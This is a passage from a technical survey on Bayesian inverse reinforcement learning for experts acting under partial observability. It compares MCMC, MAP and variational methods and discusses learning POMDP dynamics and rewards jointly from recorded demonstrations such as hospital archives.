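The usual remedy is to fix either the scale of the rewards or β. In the tiger example, the penalty for listening serves as the unit, so a penalty of 100 for meeting the tiger means that it is as bad as listening a hundred times. The analyst can then estimate β as well. If nothing fixes the unit, only ratios between rewards are meaningful, and it makes no sense to compare how much two doctors care about an outcome.

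The softmax rule is an assumption about how people choose actions. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds* cites experiments in which the rule predicted human actions well. But it implies that mistakes at different steps are independent, which is doubtful for a doctor who has misread a guideline. It also assumes that the expert judges actions by Q-values that presume perfect choices from the next step on, although the same rule predicts more mistakes.

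Other rules fit the same formula. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) mentions one in which the expert is rational apart from occasional lapses, and another in which the probability of a whole trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. Each rule gives a different likelihood, and therefore a different posterior from the same record.

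### What the prior assumes

Most of the priors Ramachandran and Amir suggest treat the reward at each state as independent of the others. A uniform prior gives the same probability to every value between −R_max and R_max. Gaussian and Laplace priors peak at zero, and suit problems in which most states have little or no reward. For problems with a goal to reach, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range, because they expect a few states to have a high reward and the rest a low one.

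The rewards of different states are often unlikely to be independent. In an adventure game where an agent looks for treasure, whether a door is locked makes no difference once the agent has the treasure, so states that then differ only in the lock should have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir expressed this with an Ising prior, a formula from the physics of magnets that links the rewards of neighbouring states. In their tests, it led to smaller errors than the uniform and Gaussian priors. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* models the reward as a function of a state's features. It infers the reward at selected feature values and uses the correlations between states to estimate the rest.

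In a POMDP, the prior should still be over the rewards of hidden states, not of beliefs, since a belief has no reward of its own. In their tiger experiment, Makino and Takeuchi treated the penalty for listening and the reward for finding the prize as known, and gave the reward for meeting the tiger a Gaussian prior with a mean of −50 and a standard deviation of 50. The two known rewards fix the scale of the reward function in advance.

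With less prior knowledge, the expert's behaviour cannot distinguish between some rewards, and only the prior determines their relative probabilities. The previous section described a shaped version of the tiger reward, in which "tiger on the left" has a potential of 4. If the rewards for all six combinations of action and tiger position have independent Gaussian priors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50, the original reward is 1.04 times as probable as the shaped one. Both give the expert the same action probabilities at every belief, so the ratio stays at 1.04 however many demonstrations are recorded.

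### Drawing rewards from the posterior

When there are more than a few unknown parameters, the analyst needs MCMC. If the expert acts on beliefs and the dynamics are known, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the belief update over the record to find the expert's belief before each action. This happens only once, because the beliefs do not depend on the reward.
2. Choose a starting reward R, for instance by drawing one from the prior.
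3. Propose a new reward R′ by making a small random change to R.
4. Solve the POMDP for R′, which gives the Q-value of every action at every belief in the record.
5. Convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax rule, and multiply the probabilities of the recorded actions.
6. Multiply the result by the prior probability of R′. Compare this with the same product for R, and move to R′ or stay at R by the MCMC rule described earlier.
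7. Save the current reward and go back to step 3.

In the worked example, a proposal to move from a penalty of 100 to one of 20 would be accepted about one time in ten. The analyst discards the first part of the walk, which still reflects the starting point, and treats the rest as a sample from the posterior. In their tiger experiment, Makino and Takeuchi took 1,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every tenth reward from the rest, for a total of 90.

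Step 4 takes nearly all the time. A POMDP solver usually represents the Q-values of an action by a set of vectors. Each vector holds the value of one plan in every hidden state, and the Q-value at a belief is the weighted average for the best plan:

Q(b, a) = max over α in Γ(a) of Σ_s α(s) b(s)

where Γ(a) is the set of vectors for action a. The number of plans that might be worth keeping grows very quickly. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, which puts it among problems with no known efficient method. With an unlimited number of steps it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Practical solvers such as SARSOP approximate the answer by concentrating on a sample of the beliefs that the agent can actually reach.

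Makino and Takeuchi also tested a system that sells train tickets by voice, with 192 hidden states and 15 unknown parameters. They gave the solver 40 seconds per candidate and abandoned sampling because it would have taken too long. Their sampler calls the solver once for each unknown parameter at every step, so the 1,000 steps used in the tiger experiment would have taken about a week for each demonstration. By contrast, updating the belief over a 300-step demonstration takes about 11 million multiplications, which a computer finishes in well under a second. They instead searched for the single most probable set of parameters, and the resulting policy performed worse than the expert's. They suggest that the solver may have had too little time, which would have made the likelihoods inaccurate.

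A cruder solver would be faster but could distort the answer. QMDP, for example, assumes that the state will become visible after the current step. In the tiger problem it adds the same constant to the value of every action, so its action probabilities match those of the short-sighted expert exactly. If the real expert plans ahead, an analyst using QMDP would report odds of 10 to 1 when the correct odds are about 3 to 1.

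For visible states, Ramachandran and Amir reduced the computation with their PolicyWalk algorithm, which stores the best policy for the current reward. As long as that policy stays the best, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and are quick to update. When another action becomes better than the policy's choice in some state, the algorithm updates the policy, usually in a few steps. This method requires checking every state. With hidden states there are infinitely many beliefs to check, and checking a finite number of them can miss a change in the best policy. Makino and Takeuchi suggest a related way to reduce computation, starting the solver from the solution of a similar POMDP.

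Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, N. The proof requires the maximum reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They consider this harmless because the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards, but with β fixed, smaller rewards imply a more random expert. The guarantee therefore covers experts who become less reliable as the problem grows. If β rose with N to compensate, the same bound would grow exponentially. The proof also treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, although in the softmax rule it changes with the reward.

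### The full posterior, its mean and its peak

Analysts often want a single reward estimate. The posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error, and the posterior median minimizes the expected absolute error. A third option is the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Ramachandran and Amir prove a stronger result: an agent that has to act for the expert, and can learn nothing more about the reward, does best on average by following the optimal policy for the mean reward. This is because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average value over the possible rewards equals its value under the mean reward. The same holds in a POMDP with known dynamics, where a policy's value is also a weighted sum of the rewards, as it was for the tiger expert.

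The MAP estimate can lead to a bad decision when an unlikely reward has serious consequences. Suppose the posterior gives a probability of 0.9 to a penalty of 20 and 0.1 to a penalty of 1,000. An agent that looks one step ahead and uses the most probable reward would open the right-hand door at a belief of 0.85. But the mean penalty is 118, which makes opening the door worth −9.2, so the agent should listen again.

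The MAP estimate is easier to compute, however, and it links the Bayesian approach to the older ones. Ramachandran and Amir show that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and completely known. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit most other earlier algorithms into the same framework and present a method that uses gradient ascent on the posterior. With hidden states, the analyst still has to solve the POMDP again for each new reward, because the gradient depends on the Q-values.

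Makino and Takeuchi compared the sampler's estimates with MAP estimates in a problem with hidden states. They simulated 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, with a true penalty of 100. Both methods also had to infer three of the environment's probabilities. The sampler's estimates of the penalty averaged about 86, and the MAP estimates about 82. Both averages lie between the true value and the prior mean of 50, as expected from so short a record. The typical error was 19 for the sampler and 22 for the MAP search. The sampler also gave an average standard deviation of 22, close to its actual error, so its uncertainty was about right in this small problem.

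Even the mean can mislead someone who wants to understand the expert. In the four-state example at the start of this section, averaging the three explanations would give moderate rewards to three states, although only one of them matters in each explanation. Bajgar and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in a grid of nine squares where the expert always heads for one corner and the episode ends there. The corner may have a positive reward, or it may have a mildly negative one and the expert goes there to escape worse squares. In the sampled rewards, the corner was negative only when the other squares were negative too, a connection that the nine average rewards would not show.

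An agent can also use the full posterior to act cautiously. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared policies that maximise the average return with policies that maximise the return in the worst tenth of cases, using 100 random grids of 64 squares. With an accurate posterior, the cautious policy scored 62 in those worst cases, compared with 60 for the ordinary one, but it scored about 4 points lower on average. In this test, knowing the full posterior made little difference to how well an agent could act.

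### Faster inference when the state is visible

Two lines of work avoid solving the forward problem again for every proposed reward. Both assume an expert who sees the state.

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a neural network can need hours of training to solve one hard task, and that a sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times. They use variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a simple family of distributions, here Gaussians, and looks for the member q that comes closest to the posterior. That amounts to maximising

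E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R))

The first term rewards a good fit to the demonstrations. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for straying from the prior.

The first term still requires Q-values for every reward that has positive probability under q. The AVRIL algorithm avoids this by training two networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward at each state, and the other outputs a single set of Q-values. The training objective favors Q-values that predict the expert's actions, a reward distribution close to the prior, and agreement between the two networks. To enforce agreement, AVRIL takes two consecutive steps from the record, (s, a) and (s′, a′), computes the implied reward Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), and requires this value to be likely under q. A weight λ sets how strict the requirement is.

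Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to daily intensive care records to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and, in a second version, whether they would also give antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy of the methods compared in both versions, but the margins were small. On one common measure of ranking quality for the ventilator task, where 1 is perfect, every method scored between 0.90 and 0.92. The learned reward for ventilation rose sharply as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. Since nobody knows the doctors' true reward, these tests measure how well AVRIL predicts actions, not how accurate its posterior is. AVRIL also treats the patient's recorded condition as the complete state, so it can't represent a doctor's suspicions about the cause.

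Bajgar and colleagues checked the posterior itself on the nine-square grid, where the goal has a reward of 10 and an obstacle has one of −30. AVRIL's distributions were so narrow that both true values were extremely unlikely under them. They attribute this to AVRIL's single set of Q-values, which ties the reward to one estimate without accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate. AVRIL also failed to detect the obstacle, because the expert never stepped on it and the algorithm doesn't use the dynamics. A version with access to the dynamics did detect it.

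Their own method, ValueWalk, goes back to MCMC but reverses the order of the calculation. It proposes a set of Q-values and derives the reward from them with the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Computing the reward from the Q-values takes one pass over the states, whereas finding the Q-values for a given reward takes repeated passes until the values settle. ValueWalk then computes the prior from the reward and the likelihood from the Q-values. It also applies a correction factor, because equal steps in Q-values are not equal steps in rewards. Because the whole calculation is smooth, the algorithm can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant but still plausible values.

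The table shows how many seconds each method needed per effective sample in the tests by Bajgar and colleagues. Successive samples in a random walk resemble each other, so it can take many of them to give as much information as one independent draw. That number of samples counts as one effective sample.

| Method | Grid of 9 squares | Grid of 36 squares | Grid of 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
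| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.8 | 4.2 | 18 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9.0 | 246 |

On the smallest grid, ValueWalk's samples did not differ significantly from PolicyWalk's, so ValueWalk's greater speed did not change the result. On three control tasks with continuous states, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, ValueWalk reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, but it took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

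*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called QVIRL. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values, including their correlations, and derives the reward distribution from it. The maximum in the Bellman equation does not preserve the Gaussian shape, so QVIRL replaces the result with a Gaussian of about the same mean and variance. In the tests on 100 random grids, the expert gave five demonstrations of five steps each. The second column below shows how often the true reward lay inside the method's 90% interval. The third gives the score of the policy for the mean reward, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

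| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL did this badly even though the comparison used the λ that worked best for it on separate test grids. If λ is too low, AVRIL's posterior falls back to the prior, and if λ is too high, it shrinks towards a point. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen pixels. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior.

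### Back to hidden states

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have extended AVRIL, ValueWalk or QVIRL to experts who act on beliefs. QVIRL and the variational posterior in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* both assume visible states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, from 2025, still cites Makino and Takeuchi's 2012 work as the extension of the Bayesian method to POMDPs.

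Q-values are hard to sample in a POMDP because most sets of them do not correspond to any reward for states and actions. With visible states, there is one Q-value and one reward for each state and action, so every set of Q-values corresponds to some reward. The tiger problem has six rewards, one for each action and tiger position, but Q-values at infinitely many beliefs. If the computer proposed those Q-values freely, the reward that the Bellman equation gives at each belief would almost never be the average of the rewards for the two tiger positions, weighted by the belief. Dropping this requirement would again allow the log-probability reward, which fits any behaviour without explaining it.

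Two related methods avoid part of the difficulty. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reconstructs beliefs and learns a reward from them without planning, which is possible because its data include judgements about which of two trajectories is better. An archive of medical records contains no such judgements, and the method returns a single estimate rather than a posterior. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) computes a posterior over rewards for a learner who sees less than the expert. Its expert sees the true state and so never demonstrates how to gather information. The prior must therefore supply the penalty for exploring, whereas the expert in the tiger problem reveals something about that penalty each time they listen.

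Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) come closer in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*. They study continuous movement by people or machines with noisy senses, and replace the true dynamics with linear approximations around the observed path. Computing the likelihood of a set of costs then takes a single pass through the data. The approximation suits steering or reaching, where a small change in belief leads to a small change in action, but the tiger expert switches abruptly from listening to opening a door.

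Another option is to do the planning in advance. Inverse rational control, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences* describes it, first learns a map from a range of reward functions to their optimal policies. The analyst can then look up the policy for each candidate reward function without running a solver. The quality of the answer depends on how accurate the map is across the entire range.

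Cognitive scientists have faced the same bottleneck. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled how people attribute beliefs and desires to others as inference in a POMDP. Recent systems in this tradition, such as the one in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), compute a joint posterior over a person's goal and belief. Unlike the methods above, they assume that the observer sees the true state of the world, and they infer a goal, from which the reward follows. *MMToM-QA* (2024) identifies the policy as the computational bottleneck and replaces the planner with a language model that predicts the next action from a goal and a belief. That model learns from examples labelled with the true state, the belief and the goal. A hospital archive has none of these labels, so an analyst would have to generate them by simulation,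 which again requires a model of the environment and a planner.

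## How are the environment and the reward learned together from recorded data?

An analyst with only a hospital archive has to estimate the transition probabilities T, the observation probabilities O, the starting distribution b₀ and the reward R from the same record. The analyst still has to specify the list of possible hidden states, the discount factor γ, and usually the inverse temperature β in advance. Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, argue that the list of states is reasonable to assume in medicine because doctors already think in terms of established stages of disease.

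### Estimating the dynamics first

The first stage of the two-stage method ignores the reward, which reduces the POMDP to an input-output hidden Markov model. Actions are the inputs, observations are the outputs, and a hidden state connects them. The analyst looks for the dynamics that make the recorded observations most probable, given the recorded actions. The second stage treats these dynamics as known and infers the reward.

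It may seem odd that anyone could learn how reliable the sounds in the tiger problem are without ever seeing the tiger. The evidence lies in how often the sounds agree. Two sounds in a row come from the same side with probability 0.745 if each is right 85% of the time, and with probability 0.545 if each is right 65% of the time. (An accuracy of 15% would produce the same agreement as 85%, with the names of the two hidden states swapped.)

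The usual algorithm for this stage is Baum–Welch, a form of expectation-maximisation (EM). It starts with a guess at the dynamics and uses the whole record, including later steps, to work out how probable each hidden state was at each step. It then counts events in proportion to those probabilities. If the tiger was on the left with probability 0.9 when a sound came from the left, that sound counts as 0.9 of a correct sound and 0.1 of a wrong one. The totals give new estimates of the dynamics, and the algorithm repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. It can get stuck at a set of values that no small change improves, even though a very different set would fit better.

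A mistake in the first stage carries over into the reward. For example, the expert in the previous section looks one step ahead, listens twice, hears the tiger on the left both times and opens the right-hand door. With a listening accuracy of 0.85, these three actions favoured a penalty of 100 over a penalty of 20 by 10 to 1. If the first stage had put the accuracy at 0.65, the belief that the tiger is on the left would be 0.78 after two sounds instead of 0.97. An expert who stood to lose 100 would almost never open a door with that belief, so the same actions would favour a penalty of 20 by about 14 to 1.

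### Letting the expert's choices count

Makino and Takeuchi infer the dynamics and the reward together. Let θ stand for all the unknown parameters. The probability of the record is the product of the probabilities of its entries, each given everything that came before:

P(D | θ) = P(a₁ | θ) × P(z₁ | a₁, θ) × P(a₂ | a₁, z₁, θ) × P(z₂ | a₁, z₁, a₂, θ) × …

The factors alternate between what the expert does and how the environment responds. The belief b_t summarises everything before step t, so it can replace the history in every factor. Collecting the actions in one product and the observations in another gives

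P(D | θ) = Π_t P(a_t | b_t, θ) × Π_t P(z_t | b_t, a_t, θ)

The action part is the softmax likelihood from the previous section. The observation part is the likelihood that Baum–Welch maximises, and each of its terms is the denominator of the belief update.

The reward appears only in the action part, while the dynamics appear in both parts because the expert needs them to update beliefs and plan. The two-stage method estimates the dynamics from the observation part alone, so it ignores any information about them in the expert's choices.

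Those choices can reveal a lot about how accurate the expert thinks the sounds are. An expert who opens a door at a lead of two sounds presumably thinks they are more than 65% accurate, since at 65% the best policy is to wait for a lead of five. The table shows the calculation for the same three actions, with two possible values for the accuracy and two for the penalty. Each of the four combinations has a prior probability of one quarter.

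| Accuracy | Penalty | Probability of the three actions | Probability that the second sound matches the first | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.745 | 0.76 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.745 | 0.07 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.545 | 0.01 |
| 0.65 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.545 | 0.16 |

The sounds alone would give the higher accuracy a probability of only 0.58. Adding the expert's choices raises it to 0.83, or to 0.98 if the analyst already knows that the penalty is 100. The most probable wrong explanation combines two errors, a lower accuracy and a smaller penalty.

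The method assumes that the expert knows the true dynamics, as Makino and Takeuchi state explicitly. The same θ appears in both parts of the likelihood. If the expert wrongly believed that the sounds were 65% accurate, the actions would move the estimate towards 65% and the sounds would move it towards their true accuracy, so the result might describe neither the world nor the expert's view of it. The assumption is easier to defend for a doctor with long experience of a test than for one who has just started using it.

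### Why unknown dynamics make inference harder

With known dynamics and a fixed policy, an expert's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, and changing the penalty doesn't change the weights. Changing the accuracy does. If each sound is right with probability p, an expert who opens a door at a lead of two finds the prize with probability

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

which is 0.78 at an accuracy of 0.65, 0.90 at 0.75 and 0.97 at 0.85. The middle value isn't halfway between the others, so the relationship is not linear. In a longer problem, every further step multiplies in another transition probability and another observation probability.

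Learning the dynamics together with the reward makes the computation harder. The analyst can no longer compute the expert's beliefs once and reuse them, because each proposed set of dynamics implies different beliefs. The shortcut in Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk relies on linearity and no longer applies when the dynamics change. Hüyük and colleagues show that computing a single gradient of the action likelihood with respect to the unknown parameters is in general at least as hard as solving a POMDP, and that the gradient lacks the convex shape on which standard solvers depend.

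According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Herman and colleagues learned rewards and transition probabilities together in 2016 for experts who see the state. This avoids one of these difficulties, because such experts have no beliefs to reconstruct.

### The sampler and the search

Makino and Takeuchi's sampler works as follows.

1. Draw starting values for all the parameters from the prior.
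2. Given these values and the record, draw a full sequence of hidden states, for example which door the tiger was behind at each step.
3. Choose a parameter and draw a new value for it, given the imagined states and the recorded observations but ignoring the expert's choices.
4. Solve the POMDP with the new value, rerun the belief update over the record, and compute the probability of the expert's actions.
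5. Keep or reject the new value by the usual MCMC rule, comparing that probability with the old one.
6. Do the same for the other parameters, in random order, and return to step 2.

Once the hidden states are filled in, step 3 needs only counting. Suppose that 40 of the 47 sounds heard while the tiger was on the left, according to the filled-in states, were correct. Makino and Takeuchi's prior for this accuracy is a Beta(5, 3) distribution, which is equivalent to having already heard 5 correct and 3 wrong sounds. Adding the 40 correct and 7 wrong sounds gives a Beta(45, 10) distribution, from which step 3 draws the new accuracy. The observations carry no information about the penalty, so step 3 draws its new value from the prior.

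Step 5 needs only the action part of the likelihood because the draw in step 3 already accounts for the observations. Step 2 can ignore the expert's choices because the expert couldn't see the tiger either. Once the dynamics and the sounds are fixed, those choices add no information about where it was.

The alternative is to search for the single most probable set of parameters. Makino and Takeuchi do this with COBYLA, which needs no gradients. It evaluates the posterior at several nearby points, fits a linear approximation through them and moves in the direction in which the approximation rises fastest. This takes far fewer calls to the POMDP solver than sampling, but the search can stop at a local peak.

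Acting on the sampler's output is also more complicated when the dynamics are unknown. With known dynamics, the agent could plan for the mean reward, but that result depended on linearity and doesn't justify averaging the sampled dynamics. Makino and Takeuchi instead build a larger POMDP whose hidden state includes which sample is assumed to be true. Each of the 90 samples starts out equally likely, and the agent gradually learns which one fits as it acts.

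### The tiger and the ticket machine

The previous section gave the tiger experiment's results for the penalty. The methods also had to estimate three probabilities: that the tiger was on the left (0.6), that a sound was correct when the tiger was on the left (0.85), and that a sound was correct when the tiger was on the right (also 0.85). Each method learned from one 100-step demonstration at a time, in which a simulated expert opened a door about 22 times. The expert followed a softmax policy with a β of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the root mean squared error of each estimate.

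| Parameter | Observations only, sampler | Observations only, EM | Joint, sampler | Joint, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger is on the left | 0.143 | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.059 |
| Hearing accuracy, tiger on the left | 0.189 | 0.145 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| Hearing accuracy, tiger on the right | 0.241 | 0.170 | 0.057 | 0.061 |

Errors of this kind usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data. As a rough guide, a method that ignores the expert's choices would need a record 10 to 16 times as long to estimate the accuracy on the left as well as the joint sampler does. With only 100 steps, the estimates from the sampler that used observations alone stayed close to its prior. For the right, they averaged 0.66, compared with a prior mean of 0.625 and a true value of 0.85. Its samples were also too tightly clustered, with a standard deviation for the left of 0.080, less than half of the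 actual error. The joint sampler's standard deviation was 0.040, close to its error of 0.047.

Makino and Takeuchi then computed a policy from each estimate and simulated it for 100,000 steps. Policies from the joint methods did not do much worse than the expert, but those based on observations alone were occasionally very bad.

The experiment has two limitations. The simulated experts met every assumption of the joint method exactly, including perfect knowledge of the dynamics and a known β. The methods that ignored the expert's choices never inferred a reward, so the experiment did not test the full two-stage method.

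The ticket machine from the previous section was a harder test of the same idea, with a known reward. The machine has unreliable voice recognition and can say one of nine words, wait or issue a ticket. Four of the unknown parameters describe which routes customers prefer, nine describe how they talk, and two describe recognition errors. Each of the 12 demonstrations covered about 27 customers. Policies from the joint search earned significantly more reward than policies learned from observations alone, but less than the expert. This is evidence that an expert's choices help in learning the dynamics of a much larger problem, but because the reward was known, the experiment did not test whether a reward can be recovered at that scale.

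### A simulated diagnosis

Hüyük and colleagues compared the two-stage and joint methods in a simulated clinic they call DIAG. Each patient is either healthy or diseased and stays that way. At each step, the doctor can keep monitoring or declare the patient healthy or diseased. Monitoring gives a test result that is wrong 40% of the time. The simulated doctor tends to stop at a confidence of about 90%, which takes about six more results pointing one way than the other. A doctor who always waited for a lead of six would need 25 tests on average.

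Each method was given the records of 100 patients and the fact that patients' conditions don't change, but had to learn the test's error rates and the share of patients with the disease. The comparison included INTERPOLE, proposed by Hüyük and colleagues, which directly learns which actions go with which beliefs and infers no reward. Belief mismatch measures how far the estimated beliefs are from the doctor's, and policy mismatch measures how far the estimated action probabilities are from the doctor's. Both are in thousandths. The last column is the error, in steps, in predicting when the doctor stops.

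| Method | Belief mismatch | Policy mismatch | Stopping-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, with a reward | 42.7 ± 34.0 | 62.1 ± 29.1 | 6.41 ± 1.80 |
| Two-stage, without a reward | 42.7 ± 34.0 | 47.9 ± 18.9 | 6.34 ± 1.48 |
| Joint, with a reward (Makino and Takeuchi) | 26.1 ± 5.6 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 5.42 ± 0.69 |
| Joint, without a reward (INTERPOLE) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.2 | 5.38 ± 1.14 |
| Recurrent neural network trained to imitate | – | 6.7 ± 1.4 | 5.91 ± 1.29 |

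The joint method's policy mismatch is about a thirtieth of the two-stage method's. Their stopping times differ much less, by one step out of about six, which is within the reported spread. A wrong model of the doctor's reasoning can evidently predict the doctor's behaviour almost as well as a good one.

INTERPOLE came first on every measure, but it had an advantage because Hüyük and colleagues generated the doctor's behaviour from INTERPOLE's own family of policies. That behaviour wasn't generated from a reward, so DIAG can't be used to measure how accurately any method recovers one.

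### Did the samplers run long enough?

The settings for the two reward-based methods also raise doubts about whether the chains converged. Every reward starts within a few thousandths of zero, and each proposal changes it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001. The chain runs for 1,000 samples, but in the joint method about half the proposals change the dynamics instead, leaving about 500 for the reward. Hüyük and colleagues discard the first 500 samples and average every tenth one after that. They report no convergence checks, such as whether chains with different starting points end up in the same place.

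A random walk of 500 such steps typically ends about 0.02 from where it began. Rewards that small would make the three actions almost equally likely, unless a discount factor close to 1 magnified them. But at even odds the doctor nearly always keeps monitoring, so a policy that chose among the three actions at random would have a mismatch there of about 1,100 thousandths, compared with the joint method's score of 2.1 thousandths.

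Another result is equally hard to reconcile with these settings. Hüyük and colleagues also ran the joint method on real records of Alzheimer's patients, and one of the rewards it found was 0.475. Steps with a standard deviation of 0.001 have an average size of 0.0008, so all 500 would have added up to only 0.4 even if they had gone in the same direction. Either the programs differed from the description or something else set the scale of the rewards. Until this is resolved, the exact figures for the two reward-based methods deserve little weight.

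The case for learning the dynamics and the behaviour together doesn't depend on these figures, though. The two methods without a reward use no sampler and describe the doctor's policy in the same way. The main difference is that INTERPOLE uses the doctor's actions to help learn the dynamics, and the two-stage version doesn't. Using the actions this way lowered the policy mismatch from 47.9 to 0.8. The two-stage results are similar with and without a reward, which suggests that most of the error comes from the first stage.

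No test has yet compared how well both methods recover a known true reward. Makino and Takeuchi's experiment did not include the two-stage method, and DIAG had no true reward to recover.

### Newer ways to learn the dynamics

Most recent work on learning POMDPs from data aims to improve control rather than infer rewards, but many of its methods could replace Baum–Welch in the first stage.

One improvement is to carry uncertainty about the model into the reward inference. Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming*, point out that uncertainty about transitions is easy to estimate by counting them when states are visible, but not when states are hidden. They draw many possible models from a posterior and choose a policy that performs acceptably across them. An analyst could likewise infer the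 reward under each sampled model and combine the answers. In the small tiger example, this would give the penalty of 100 a probability of 0.56. That is better than the 0.07 from settling on the wrong accuracy, but worse than the 0.77 from joint inference, because the expert's choices are still not used to infer the accuracy.

Neural networks can also replace the probability tables. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to carry out the two steps of the belief update, using only recorded actions and observations. This avoids the computation MCMC requires and works with continuous states, such as the condition of a railway track. But training determines what the hidden variables mean, so a reward defined on them could be hard to interpret.

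Language models can supply knowledge that the data lack. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to write the dynamics and the reward as short programs. They test the programs against ten demonstrations and send the failures back to the model for repair. Their system requires access to the hidden states after each episode, which in a hospital would mean a definitive diagnosis for every visit. When the system learned only from the demonstrations, it often missed events absent from them. In one grid world, for example, the agent walked into lava because none of the demonstrations included that event.

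*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for hidden states. Its system, Pinductor, scores each program by how well the beliefs it implies predict the next observation. Pinductor did about as well as the system of Curtis and colleagues in several grid worlds and the easiest version of Minesweeper. In a block-stacking task, it won 60% of episodes, while the Curtis system won 100%. Six and colleagues attribute part of the gap to one rule that the demonstrations did not determine, about what the gripper does at the end of the row.

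Pinductor's score uses only actions and observations, so an analyst could use it unchanged. The rest of the set-up gives the learner more than a hospital archive would. The records include the rewards, researchers chose the ten demonstrations to cover the informative parts of each task, and the agent could then interact with the task for three episodes. The programs also vary from run to run. When Six and colleagues sent the language model the same request 50 times, it returned a correct model of the block task 36% of the time.

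A model can also predict future observations correctly while having the wrong transition and observation probabilities. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) found that EM consistently learned such models when they tested it on several small problems, including the tiger problem. Their own method recovers the full model of the tiger problem by analysing how past and future observations correlate, but it needs a long record of randomly chosen actions, which expert demonstrations don't provide.

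Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, prove when a good fit does guarantee accurate dynamics. In the simpler case, with no more states than observations, the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the length of the record if these conditions hold:

- The decision-maker acts on the latest observation alone and takes every action with at least some minimum probability.
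- Different mixtures of hidden states produce different distributions of observations.
- For every action, the transition matrix is invertible, so that different beliefs before the action remain different after it.
- The process keeps returning to every state.

The tiger expert violates the first condition in two ways, by remembering earlier sounds and by almost never opening a door when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. Opening a door also violates the third condition, because the tiger's new position doesn't depend on the old one. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Zhang and colleagues show how to relax some of them, so the dynamics may still be learnable from such data, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

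Even when the theorem applies, the data determine the states only up to a relabelling, like the earlier swap of 85% for 15% accuracy. This matters when the analyst's prior refers to a particular state, such as death or remission. Zhang and colleagues suggest identifying each state by a known signature, such as a test result that is common only in that state.

Recorded data cannot always distinguish one set of dynamics from another. Shaw and colleagues construct two POMDPs, each with three states, two of which always look alike within that POMDP. The transition probabilities differ between the POMDPs, but every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of observations in both. The expert's choices may not distinguish them either. The beliefs in one POMDP are a fixed linear transformation of the beliefs in the other, and applying the inverse transformation to the rewards gives every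 action the same expected reward in both after every history. An expert with the original reward in the first POMDP and an expert with the transformed reward in the second would therefore produce records with the same distribution, and collecting more data would not help tell them apart.

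## Which rewards does a fixed data set leave possible?

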